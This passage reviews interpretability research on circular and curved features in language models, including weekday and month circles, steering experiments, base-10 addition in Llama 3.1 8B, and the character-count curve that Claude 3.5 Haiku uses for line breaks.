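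The method was tested on synthetic data in which each point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. It recovered both circles almost exactly from a dictionary with up to 64 latents trained on these points. The test was easy because the number of clusters was set to two and the circles were never present together.

A search by cosine similarity can find a tiled circle but may miss a spanned one. Seven latents spaced evenly around a circle have a similarity of 0.62 to their neighbours, which is above the 0.5 cut-off. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down have similarities of 0 or −1, so the same cut-off would separate them. If varying intensity has the effect that Michaud and colleagues describe in their shell experiments, SAEs would tend to learn the four-latent arrangement. Engels and colleagues suggest improving the search by also considering which latents are active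 together.

### The circles that the search found

Engels and colleagues found circles in GPT-2 small for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. They picked out these clusters by eye after examining about 500 of the 1,000 clusters. The weekday cluster ranked 9th, the month cluster 28th and the year cluster 15th by the product of the two scores.

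These ranks support using the scores to narrow a search, though many clusters without an obvious interpretation scored just as well. The ranking also depends on how one combines the scores. Ranking each cluster by the better of its positions on the two scores put the weekdays 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

The circles are usually clearest in the plane of the second and third principal components. The first component represents intensity, and the circle widens as intensity increases. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone, where the angle around it gives the day and the distance from its tip gives the intensity. A cone is still linear in Olah's sense. Michaud and colleagues' thick shells resemble a cone more than their hollow spheres do.

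The layer 8 dictionary for Mistral 7B also yielded circles for weekdays and months. These included points for related words, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. Changing the number of neighbours linked to each latent in the search had little effect on the circles, and the weekday cluster still appeared over a moderate range of similarity cut-offs.

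Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 Mistral clusters by hand and found no other feature that was both interesting and clearly irreducible. They are unsure why. They may have failed to recognise what some high-scoring clusters represent, most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, or the clustering may be too weak to find them. There may also be few such features to find.

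Several choices in the search favour small, tiled features. The search scores one plane at a time, so a surface that needs four or five dimensions might not stand out in any single plane. The Mistral results come from one layer out of 32. The handful of circles found is therefore a lower bound on the number of multidimensional features, and the true number is probably much higher.

We also can't estimate from the number of circles how much unexplained variance they cause. The search examines only what a dictionary reconstructs, so the weekday and month circles are part of the variance that the dictionary explains. If an SAE failed to reconstruct some other manifold, the search could not find it. The weekday cluster does illustrate how an SAE can split the description of one manifold across several latents, because the circle becomes visible only when a researcher combines the latents in the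 cluster.

### Changing the day inside the model

To test whether circles in a model's activations affect its output, Engels and colleagues used prompts whose answers depend on the day or month, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". There are 49 weekday prompts, with durations of one to seven days, and 144 month prompts, with durations of one to twelve months. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the model scored the right day or month above all the others.

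| Correct answers | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic, so having a circle is not enough to do the task. The two larger models make different errors. Mistral was one day early in 13 of its 18 weekday errors, as if it had the order of the days right but miscounted. Llama answered "Tuesday" to six of the seven questions that started from Thursday.

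The weekday scores also vary between studies. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 86% for Llama and 59% for Mistral on 49 nearly identical prompts, compared with 59% and 63% here. The two studies rank the models in opposite order, so neither is a good basis for saying which is better at the weekday task.

To edit the circle, Engels and colleagues collected the activation vectors at the day token (such as "Monday") from all the prompts and reduced each vector to its first five principal components. They then trained a linear probe, a map from these five numbers to two, that placed each day at its position on a unit circle. To change the day in a prompt from $\alpha$ to $\alpha'$, they replaced the activation vector with

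$$x^{*} = \bar{x} + W^{\top}P^{+}\left(\text{circle}(\alpha') - PW\bar{x}\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector over all prompts, $W$ projects onto the five components, $P$ is the probe and $P^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, which converts a position on the circle back into the five components. The new vector equals the average except in its position on the circle. The test is demanding because the edit also removes any other information about the day that the model might have used instead.

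They measured the result as the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day, where a logit is the score that the model gives to a possible next token. A negative difference means the edit worked. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, editing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token of the prompt and no longer use it at its original position.

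Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions that no prompt produces, using radii from 0 to 2 and 100 angles. When they did this at layer 5 of Mistral, the model's answers indicated that it uses the angle to determine the day.

In these tests, the probe learned the circle from the task's own prompts. Another test fitted a circular probe in the plane of the weekday cluster from the layer 8 dictionary, which came from an SAE trained on over a billion tokens of general text. The effect was nearly as strong.

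| Average logit difference after the edit (Mistral 7B) | At layer 8 | At layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe in the SAE plane, fitted at layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |
| Probe on five principal components, fitted at layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.029 |

At layer 8, the ordinary probe works somewhat better than the probe in the SAE plane. At layer 6, the ordinary probe has no useful effect, while the probe in the SAE plane works slightly better than it did at layer 8. Neighbouring layers tend to represent things similarly, so the ordinary probe had probably fitted details specific to layer 8, and the SAE plane is probably closer to what the model represents across layers. The latents of the weekday cluster therefore together contain a usable circle, though no single latent represents it.

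There is also a circle for the answer. In layer 25 of Mistral, at the final token, Engels and colleagues used regression to subtract everything that depended on the starting day alone or the duration alone. The remainder formed a clear circle in the order of the answers. They suggested that the model might compute the answer with trigonometry, as small networks trained on modular addition do. One such method, called the clock algorithm, represents both inputs as angles and combines them with identities such as

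$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$$

Rotation of this kind would handle the end of the week automatically, because five days after Saturday is an angle like any other.

### Base-10 addition in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B rotates around these circles and concluded that it does ordinary addition instead. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

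They first located the calculation with distributed alignment search, which finds a small subspace containing one piece of information. They tested a subspace by copying only that subspace from one prompt to another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December", which is two months after October. Just before the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in layer 18, they could swap the starting point or the duration at the final token of date and time questions with 93% to 99% accuracy. Just after this MLP, they could swap the answer, but swaps of the starting month worked far less often. The layer 18 MLP therefore seems to do a large part of the calculation. The pattern was similar for weekdays, months, hours and plain addition.

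Feucht and colleagues then repeated the circular probes of Engels and colleagues. They found the circle at the token for the starting day or month in layers throughout the model. But at the final token, where the calculation happens, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer was present.

The most direct evidence comes from copying activations between date questions and sums. Copying the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying it from "six months after August" into an addition prompt tended to make the model output 14. Transfers from months to addition gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14.

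Prompts with the same answer month but different sums also produced different numbers in Llama. The sums 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they are the same point on a circle of twelve months. If Llama had only rotated around that circle, the two sums would have been indistinguishable. The difference is hard to explain unless Llama calculated the sum first.

The model represents the sum on circles. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) had found a separate circle for each decimal digit of a number in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Feucht and colleagues later found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, and the other circles help to distinguish them. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account by the same team, describes the calculation as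 several small additions in parallel. For 6 + 8, the model gets 0 on the circle with period 2, and 4 on the circles with periods 5 and 10, which is consistent with a sum of 14.

They traced these additions to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP. The neurons fall into groups, each of which handles one period. The table gives the model's accuracy after two kinds of edit to this MLP, for durations of up to one full cycle.

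| Accuracy (%) | Unedited | All other neurons set to zero | The 28 neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 |
| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 |
| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 |
| Addition | 95 | 86 | 24 |

The same neurons matter in all four tasks, including the one unrelated to calendars. Removing them leaves accuracy on date questions well above chance, so the model can reach some of the answers without them.

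Steering gave weaker evidence. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the number circles on addition prompts, then used them to set a new sum in date questions. The answers moved to the intended month or hour on average, but the researchers had to make the edited circles ten times their natural size, and the edit largely failed on some prompts. They take this as a sign that these features do not fully control the later steps.

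They also point to errors on questions that pass the end of a cycle. Over durations of up to 24 months, Llama 3.1 8B was always right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of the time when it fell in a later year. A model that rotated around a circle should do equally well on both. But questions that pass the end of the year also tend to involve longer durations, which are harder anyway. For durations of up to one cycle, their figures imply an accuracy of 67% on months that pass the end of the year. For weekdays, they imply a small gap, with 89% on questions that pass the end of the week and 95% on the others. In the experiment by Engels and colleagues, Llama 3 8B got 77 of the 78 such month questions right, though that was an earlier version of the model, with different prompts and scoring restricted to month names. The errors are therefore much weaker evidence for addition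 than the transfers between tasks.

The evidence is also less complete for weekdays than for months, because it is unclear which number the model assigns to each day. The transfers between tasks made sense only if Monday was 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues call this messy and do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days, though removing the 28 neurons clearly harms its weekday answers.

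### How the two results fit together

The experiments examine different stages of the calculation. Engels and colleagues edited the circle in early layers, at the token for the starting day. Moving the point from August to September would shift the answer by a month whether Llama rotates around the circle or reads "August" from it and converts it to 8. Their edits show that later layers use the position on the circle to identify the day, but not how the model adds the duration.

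Feucht and colleagues provide good evidence about that addition in one model. They do not explain how a circular representation of August becomes the number 8, or how 14 becomes February. The circle at the day token may well be the input to the first conversion. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites Feucht and colleagues' result as evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without computing on that circle. This describes the addition step fairly, but claiming that the weekday circle has no effect on the output would be too strong.

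The circle for the answer is less well tested than the one for the starting day. Engels and colleagues found it in late layers of Mistral, and Feucht and colleagues found it in late layers of Llama 3.1. Neither team edited it to see whether the output changed, so it could be a step in choosing the answer or a consequence of having already chosen it. The evidence for base-10 addition comes only from Llama 3.1 8B and only from questions that count forwards, so Mistral might do the addition differently.

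Base-10 addition still involves multidimensional features, because each number circle also needs a plane. But it limits what a researcher can infer from a cluster in a dictionary. The weekday cluster shows how the starting day is represented, but its seven-day cycle suggests the wrong method of addition.

The edits show that two coordinates are enough to specify the day, but not whether the model needs a two-dimensional feature. Later layers could read those coordinates with seven separate detectors, each responding to one direction in the plane, and the seven edited positions would produce the same answers. Engels and colleagues leave this question to future work.

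## Is the weekday circle continuous or seven separate points?

Whether an SAE must make errors in reconstructing weekdays depends on whether activations fall between the seven days on the circle. If activations lie only along seven rays from the circle's centre, a top-k SAE with one latent per day can reconstruct them exactly, using one latent at a time. If they fill the whole circle, the same seven latents leave 6.4% of the plane's variance unexplained, according to the formula for a tiled circle. This is an inference from the geometry, not a published result.

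The answer also affects whether the weekday feature is irreducible. If the feature consists of seven rays, the axes can be rotated so that one points along Monday's ray. Every Monday activation is then zero on the other axis, and no other day's activation is. That makes the feature a mixture under the strict definition that Engels and colleagues use, so it would be reducible. Their approximate score, the mixture index, barely separates the two cases. It is 29% for seven evenly spaced points and would be about 22% for an evenly filled circle.

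### Evidence for a continuous circle

In most of their plots, Engels and colleagues saw the days at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring corners. To test whether activations could fall between the corners, they gave Mistral 7B short texts such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for all seven days. They then projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the weekday names alone. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the previous day and the "very late" version closer to the next, as expected if the angle varied continuously with time. Texts with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results. Engels and colleagues presented this evidence as plots and did not measure the shifts or compare them with the effect of words unrelated to time.

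Steering experiments offer a second argument for continuity. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They recorded the activation at the final token in layer 28 of 32 and averaged over all questions with the same answer to get one centroid per day. They then fitted a spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through all seven centroids. They fitted a second curve in the same way to the model's output probabilities over the seven days and one class for everything else.

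They then moved the activation from one day's centroid to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes an unrelated token became more probable than any day.

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the experiment with months, letters of the alphabet and ages. The table shows how far in total the outputs departed from the output curve during steering (lower is better), and the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

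| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure, steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Departure, steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Correlation, distance along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation, straight-line distance | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

They also searched in the opposite direction, for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. For weekdays, the path they found matched the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. Together these edits are good evidence that the late-layer circle for the answer affects the output. Neither Engels and colleagues nor Feucht and colleagues had tested this.

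The steering results are much weaker evidence that the circle is continuous. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, and the straight line misses them. Between neighbouring days the two paths almost coincide, because if the days are evenly spaced, the arc is never more than a tenth of the circle's radius from the straight line. A chain of short straight lines from day to day would therefore probably work about as well as the curve, even if the days were seven isolated points. The comparison may also be biased towards the curve, because Wurgaft and colleagues changed only the 64 largest principal components when they steered along it and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation, but replaced the whole activation when they steered along the straight line.

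The gradual change between neighbouring days is to be expected so close to the output. Suppose the logit for Monday starts 4 above the logit for Tuesday and falls evenly until it is 4 below. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of Monday is 98% at the start, 88% a quarter of the way along, 50% at the midpoint and 2% at the end. Converting logits into probabilities creates this smoothness, and would do so whether or not the model ever produces an activation near the midpoint on its own.

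The circular order also doesn't show whether the circle is continuous, since Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace such layouts to how often words occur together. Goodfire's own summary, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, describes seven clusters arranged in a circle and a path that the researchers fitted to them.

### Steering at an early layer

If the circle is continuous, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should represent something that later layers can use. Few layers remain after layer 28, so Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 instead. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and their main results come from Llama.

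Gupta and colleagues fitted a spline through seven day centroids, as Wurgaft and colleagues had, but took the activations from sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." A question whose answer must be a day might force the model into seven separate outputs. At the point where they measured the model's output on their sentences, day names made up only 2.1% of the next-token probability, compared with 74% for the arithmetic questions.

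When steering moved the activation at the day's token around the circle in equal steps, the output at the full stop hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, so the response looked like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. The contrast between the days and the gaps between them grew over the layers after layer 2, so it does not arise only in the final conversion to probabilities.

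The same thing happened with the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used. Steering the day's token at layer 2 produced a stepwise change, while steering the final token at layer 28 produced a smooth one. The edits differ in target as well as depth, since the first changes the day in the question and the second changes the answer. Even so, the smooth result clearly depends on where the researcher intervenes.

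Gupta and colleagues also mapped the area around the curve. They calculated, at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre, how strongly a tiny change to the layer 2 activation affects the layer 28 activation. The map has seven regions of low sensitivity, one at each day, which extend inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier studies had found that a model's activations on ordinary inputs tend to lie in such regions, called activation plateaus. Gupta and colleagues therefore interpret the seven regions as natural states, separated by regions that the model does not normally use.

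The strength of this pattern depends on the model and on the direction of the change. For points on the fitted circle, the table shows how many times more sensitive layer 28 (layer 42 in GPT-2 XL) is to a change between days than to a change at a day.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
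| Random, outside the weekday subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large ratios are all for changes along the circle. These changes turn one day into another, so later layers must respond to them somewhere on the arc to tell the days apart. High sensitivity there is good evidence that the layers sort points into days, but it does not show that the points in between are unnatural. The other directions are more relevant to that question, and the effect in those directions is modest in Llama, larger in Mistral and absent in GPT-2 XL.

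The names of the days also amplify the pattern, but they don't fully explain it. Steering changes the logits of these words a great deal even when their probabilities are tiny. When Gupta and colleagues removed 14 weekday tokens from the output, the signal became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 other tokens showed the same seven peaks, and the tokens with the clearest sevenfold pattern were unrelated to weekdays.

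Gupta and colleagues accept that low sensitivity is an imperfect sign of a natural activation, because researchers do not yet know what causes the plateaus. The high sensitivity between days could also be specific to the spline, since a different curve would pass through different points. Their searches for inputs that land between two days are therefore more direct evidence about continuity.

### Time of day

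Gupta and colleagues tried a version of Olah's "midnight on Tuesday" test on Llama, using sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]" that combined 22 clock times with each of the seven days. They measured the activation at the day's token, which comes after the time.

Clock time strongly affected the activation, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. The main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to the plane.

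The small part inside the plane moved in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported. Early times shifted the day towards the previous one, and late times towards the next. However, the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, and neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the gap between two days stood for 24 hours, 6.3 degrees would be about three hours. Phrases that have nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

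Gupta and colleagues tested whether the model uses these shifts by editing the day's activation. They took sentences that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and calculated the average hour that Llama predicted. Moving the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An edit of the same size along the direction that separates late from early, with the part that runs along the circle removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the edit's sign.

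Llama therefore represents the time of day at the token for the day, but as a separate feature added to the weekday feature. This fits the view that an activation is a sparse sum of features, and a dictionary could represent these two with different latents. It also greatly weakens the original argument from "very early" and "very late", although that experiment used Mistral and the causal test used Llama.

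### Uncertainty between two days

Points between Monday and Tuesday might instead mean that the model is unsure which day is correct. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The sentences covered every pair of days and five levels of preference, from always the first day to always the second. They measured the layer 28 activation at the full stop.

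As the preference between the two days became more even, the activations moved inwards along one day's ray instead of around the circle. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the sentence left no doubt about the day. Their average angle from the nearest day's ray stayed at about 0.2 of the gap between days. When the preference shifted to the other day, 76% to 95% of activations were on that day's side, and they moved outwards again as the preference grew stronger.

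Averaging can hide this arrangement. If half of the activations for an even split lie near Monday and half near Wednesday, their mean lies between the two, even though few individual activations do. Gupta and colleagues therefore examined the two groups separately.

In a dictionary, this kind of uncertainty would mostly lower the value of the same latent, so no latent would be needed between the two days. But the activations do not lie exactly on the rays. The typical angle from a ray is 0.2 of the gap between neighboring days, or about 10 degrees, so reconstructing an activation with a single latent leaves a squared error of about 3% of the activation's squared length within the plane.

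Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave the same general result. The evidence is clearest for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the two groups overlap too much to separate cleanly, so the test is least informative about the arcs between those days, where a continuous circle would have its intermediate values.

### Weekdays in ordinary text

Things other than time and uncertainty could also fill the gaps, so Gupta and colleagues looked at ordinary web text. They took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in the name of a day. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane in Llama's layer 28, then examined where the rest fell within it.

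At first sight, the activations do not look like seven rays, because those for different days overlap heavily. Activations for the same day are scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 ring radii (the ring radius is the distance from the centre of the circle to a day), while neighbouring days are only 0.90 ring radii apart.

To find the source of the scatter, Gupta and colleagues replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, giving seven texts with the same context. The context mostly moved all seven points together by the same amount, without changing their order or orientation. When they subtracted the average of the seven points for each excerpt, the scatter within a day fell to 0.23 ring radii, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The subtraction would not have hidden a rotation around the circle, because rotating all seven points about their centre does not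 change their average.

A scatter of 0.23 ring radii is about 5% of the variance in the plane. One latent per day can capture the part of this scatter that lies along its ray by changing its intensity. If the scatter is the same in every direction, about 2.5% of the variance would remain unexplained, compared with 6.4% for an evenly filled circle. This rough estimate assumes that other latents account for the shared effect of the context. If they don't, weekday latents alone would reconstruct the plane poorly, but because of the context, not the shape of the weekday feature.

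The web-text test could also miss intermediate values. At the token "Monday", the model has just read one of seven possible words, so many activations halfway to Tuesday would be surprising. Intermediate values might be more likely at a later token, after the model has combined several clues about the date. But in these excerpts the circle shrinks to about a tenth of its size after the day's name, and the day is hard to identify from it there.

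### Colour, temperature and age

Gupta and colleagues restrict their conclusion to weekdays and leave continuously varying concepts such as colour to future work. A concept with only seven values may be especially likely to form separate states. Their paper came out in October 2026 and does not yet seem to have a published reply or an independent replication.

The result does not necessarily carry over to quantities whose intermediate values occur in the data. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a car driving in a valley. The car's position varies continuously, and activations from 100 runs traced out a curve. Moving the activations along this curve moved the predicted car smoothly up the hill, while moving them in a straight line produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination. The car passes through the positions between any two points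 on the curve, so the curve is not just an interpolation between a few averages.

Language models can also represent continuous quantities. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Llama 3.2 estimates the parameters of a normal distribution from numbers in its prompt and represents these estimates on curved manifolds. Here too, steering in a straight line moves activations off the manifold. The layout may differ even between closely related concepts. Tiblias et al. (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, found that time-related features form circles, lines and clusters.

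Colour and temperature therefore need their own tests. Text about colour uses a limited set of names, so a language model might represent colours as separate points even though colour varies continuously. An image model also receives the shades in between. For temperature, a researcher could check whether the representation of "21.5 degrees" lies between those of 21 and 22, and whether steering to that position at an early layer changes predictions that depend on temperature.

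Age is harder for a dictionary to represent than the weekdays, whether or not its values are separate. The age curve that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted passes through 91 centroids, one for each whole number from 10 to 100. If these are 91 separate rays, a dictionary could reconstruct them exactly with one active latent at a time, but it would need a latent for each age, 91 in total, compared with seven for the weekdays. With fewer, several ages would have to share a latent, and some error would remain unless more than one latent could be active.

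## The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Character counts have even more possible values than ages, and a language model must compute them from tokens that don't indicate their own length. In a study first published in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a character count to decide when to start a new line.

Source code, e-mails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and a space would bring the line to 51 characters, so a line break has to come first. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits. The model therefore needs the current count, the line width and the length of a word it has not yet produced.

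Gurnee and colleagues replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the correct line breaks with high probability at every width.

### A curve in six dimensions

A linear probe can predict the count from Haiku's activations after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A probe would also succeed if the activations lay on a helix, because height along the axis rises steadily as the curve winds around it, so this result does not establish that a single direction represents the count.

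Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis to the averages. The first six components explained 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages form a curve resembling a helix, and the curve twists further in the other three.

The 95% refers only to variance between the averages. Averaging removes most other differences between tokens, including the scatter among tokens with the same count. That scatter is considerable, since probes trained to identify the exact count are typically off by five characters.

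Similar curves exist in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found that three components explained 94% to 98% of the variance between averages in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 8B and three smaller models. They explained 79% in GPT-2, which rarely predicts line breaks correctly.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports 97% for Llama 3.1 8B with the same kind of averaging. It then compares individual tokens with an ideal helix, using three probe directions to read out each token's position. The helix captures only 69% of the variance. The rest comes from scatter and from differences between the ideal helix and the model's curve.

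### Ten latents with overlapping ranges

The dictionary for Haiku was a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that reconstructs several layers at once. Gurnee and colleagues calculated each latent's average value at every character count. Ten latents had smooth profiles that varied strongly with the count.

Each of the ten latents is active over a range of character counts, and the ranges widen as the count increases. On the word "called" in the example, two latents were active, one covering roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other roughly 45 to 65. At most counts two latents are active, and as the line gets longer, one weakens while the next grows stronger.

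Unlike the weekdays in Llama, the character count produces activations between the directions of two latents on ordinary tokens, so the dictionary has to represent intermediate positions. Averaging over many tokens could make the latents appear to overlap even if they were never active together, but Gurnee and colleagues also saw several counting latents active on single tokens.

They then reconstructed the activations from these ten latents alone and averaged the results at each count. The reconstructed curve stayed close to the original, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. The kinks probably arise because two active latents can only produce points in the plane that contains both, while the original curve bends through six dimensions. When the next latent replaces one of the pair, the reconstruction moves into a different plane and changes direction abruptly.

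### Why the curve ripples

The extra bends help the model distinguish nearby counts without using many dimensions. If the counts lay along a single direction at equal spacing, the vector for 150 characters would be 150 times as long as the vector for one character. Transformers handle such differences in length badly, partly because they repeatedly rescale their activations. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would make them easy to tell apart, but it would use a large share of the model's available dimensions for a single quantity.

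Gurnee and colleagues start from an ideal arrangement in which each count's vector is similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to all others. They look for the best approximation of this arrangement in a few dimensions. To simplify the math, they join the two ends of the range of counts to form a circle, so that the similarity between two points depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them. Fourier analysis expresses this similarity as a sum of waves, and the best low-dimensional approximation keeps only the strongest waves.

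A simplified calculation, which is not in their paper, illustrates the result. If the ideal similarity has a very narrow peak, the strongest waves are about equally strong, and keeping five dimensions gives

$$s(\theta) = \frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}$$

| Angle between two points | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity on a plain circle | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 |
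| Similarity in five dimensions | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

In five dimensions, the similarity drops faster between neighbours, becomes negative and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing". They found it in Haiku in the similarities between the average activations for different counts, between the probes and between the latents' directions.

The curve that produces these similarities has coordinates proportional to

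$$(1,\ \sqrt{2}\cos\theta,\ \sqrt{2}\sin\theta,\ \sqrt{2}\cos 2\theta,\ \sqrt{2}\sin 2\theta)$$

A point that goes once around the circle in the second and third coordinates goes around twice in the last two. This faster motion, the ripple, puts close neighbours about 1.4 times as far apart as they would be on a plain circle with vectors of the same length.

In a simulation that did not use Fourier analysis, Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a hypersphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. These points also settled into a rippled curve.

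Fourier waves explained at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. The match is close even though the Fourier model ignores how the ranges widen at higher counts. This supports the explanation but does not prove that training produced the ripples for this reason.

### Comparing the count with the line width

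Rotating the plane of the Fourier curve's slower wave by some angle, and the plane of its faster wave by twice that angle, moves every point the same distance along the curve. A single matrix can perform both rotations, and Haiku's attention heads perform a similar operation to detect the end of a line.

Within a layer, an attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It multiplies the current token's activation by one learned matrix and each earlier token's activation by another, then draws most strongly on the earlier tokens for which the two results match best. In Haiku, the line-break tokens represent the line width on a separate curve, so a head can compare that width with the character count at the current token.

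Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for 150 character counts and 150 line widths. In the original activation space, each count's probe was most similar to the probe for the equal width, but the cosine similarity reached only about 0.25. Applying the matrices of one attention head, which they call a boundary head, raised the maximum similarity to nearly 1 and aligned each count with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the line is almost full, whatever its width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

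One boundary head gives similar output for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so it is not enough to tell them apart. Other heads use different offsets, and the heads' combined output forms a curve that separates the values. Two dimensions hold 92% of the variance in this representation of the remaining characters, which covers a much smaller range than the full character count.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. On real text, 91% of the time, this boundary gave a random position that needed a line break a higher score than a random position that did not. Some errors occur because Haiku predicts the wrong next word.

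The model also builds the count curve from simpler pieces. The outputs of five attention heads in layer 0 each lie almost along a straight line, but their sum is curved. These five heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with eleven heads from the first two layers.

### Causal tests

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the count subspace by zeroing the activation's components in it at one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same dimension.

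They also changed the count in the "aluminum" example. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional count subspace was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break. A similar edit to the two-dimensional subspace for remaining characters also worked. These edits are good evidence that later layers use the subspaces, but they insert average activations for whole-number counts, so they do not show that later layers need a smooth curve between those averages.

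In a separate test, Gurnee and colleagues changed the text instead of the activations. Some counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker "@@". The model had predicted a line break in the example with a probability of 0.79, and adding this marker disrupted that prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few highly disruptive ones mostly resembled code or delimiters, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

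Todd and colleagues confirmed part of this in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing three dimensions at layer 5 sharply increased line-breaking errors. Fine-tuning the model on the correct output reduced its average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6, and fine-tuning it toward an ideal helix reduced the error to 7.3. But copying only the helix part of either fine-tuned model's activations into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so accurate line breaking also depends on activity outside those three dimensions.

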